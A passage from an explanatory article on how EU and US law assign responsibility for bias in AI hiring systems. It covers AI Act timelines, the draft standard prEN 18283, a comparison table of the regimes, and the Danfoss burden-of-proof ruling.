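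Article 25 also requires the vendor to have a written agreement with the suppliers of its components, except for most free and open-source components. The agreement has to specify the information and technical access that the vendor needs to meet its duties. It resembles the contracts between components that software engineers use, but it is weaker. The supplier has to explain its component but doesn't have to guarantee any property of the outputs that the vendor could combine with other guarantees.

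Most of this is not yet in force. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed those for high-risk systems. These will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery. So the provider of the language model already has duties under the Act, but the duty to check the hiring product for bias is still a year away.

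One reason for the delay was that technical standards weren't ready. The Act doesn't define an acceptable gap between groups or choose between measures such as demographic parity and equal opportunity. European standards bodies are supposed to turn its general requirements into procedures that companies can follow. Once the EU has listed a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. The standard on managing bias, prEN 18283, is still a draft, so following it gives no such presumption.

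The draft standard covers bias in AI systems as a whole, not just in the language model, but it doesn't cover the interviews or the offers. Even once the standard is finished, a vendor that follows it could show that it managed bias in its product properly, but not that an employer who bought the product hired fairly.

### What falls between the levels

These regimes differ in what they test, on whose data, and who has to answer for the result:

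| | What is tested | On whose data | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Title VII, in court** | One practice, or the whole process if its elements can't be separated | The employer's own applicants or staff | The employer |
| **Uniform Guidelines, until withdrawn** | The whole process, then its components if the total is unequal | The employer's own applicants | The employer |
| **Local Law 144** | The tool | The employer's past applicants, those of several employers, or a test set | The employer, using an independent auditor |
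| **AI Act, general-purpose models** | The model's documentation and, for the most capable models, systemic risks | The model provider's training and test data | The model's provider |
| **AI Act, hiring systems, from December 2027** | The system, for its intended purpose | The vendor's training and test data, and inputs the employer controls | The vendor, and the employer for how it uses the system |

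Suppose the vendor's product forwards women and men at equal rates, but managers trust a high score more when it belongs to a man. The model's provider has supplied its documents, the vendor has tested its product, and the employer has assigned a trained person to oversee it. All three could meet their duties under the AI Act while women receive far fewer offers.

Two provisions of the Act come closer to covering the whole process. Vendors must monitor their systems after selling them and, where relevant, analyse how they interact with other AI systems, though this analysis doesn't extend to a manager's judgement. Public bodies and some private companies must assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it, starting with a description of the process they will use it in. This second requirement would probably apply to a public agency such as Barcelona Activa, but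 not to most private employers.

General equality law covers some of what remains, because it applies to employers' decisions whether or not they use AI. In 1989 the European Court of Justice considered the pay system of the Danish company Danfoss, where men earned on average 6.85% more than women. The company paid individual supplements for qualities such as flexibility, and employees couldn't find out how it had calculated them. The Court held that when a pay system is this opaque, a difference between men's and women's average pay across a relatively large number of employees is enough to shift the burden of proof to the employer.

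Like the exception in Title VII, this ruling lets a court start from the outcome when the people affected can't examine the steps. It also requires the party with access to the information to explain the gap. An employer that buys a CV model from a secretive vendor may therefore have to justify results it can't explain, which gives it a good reason to demand the vendor's records before signing.
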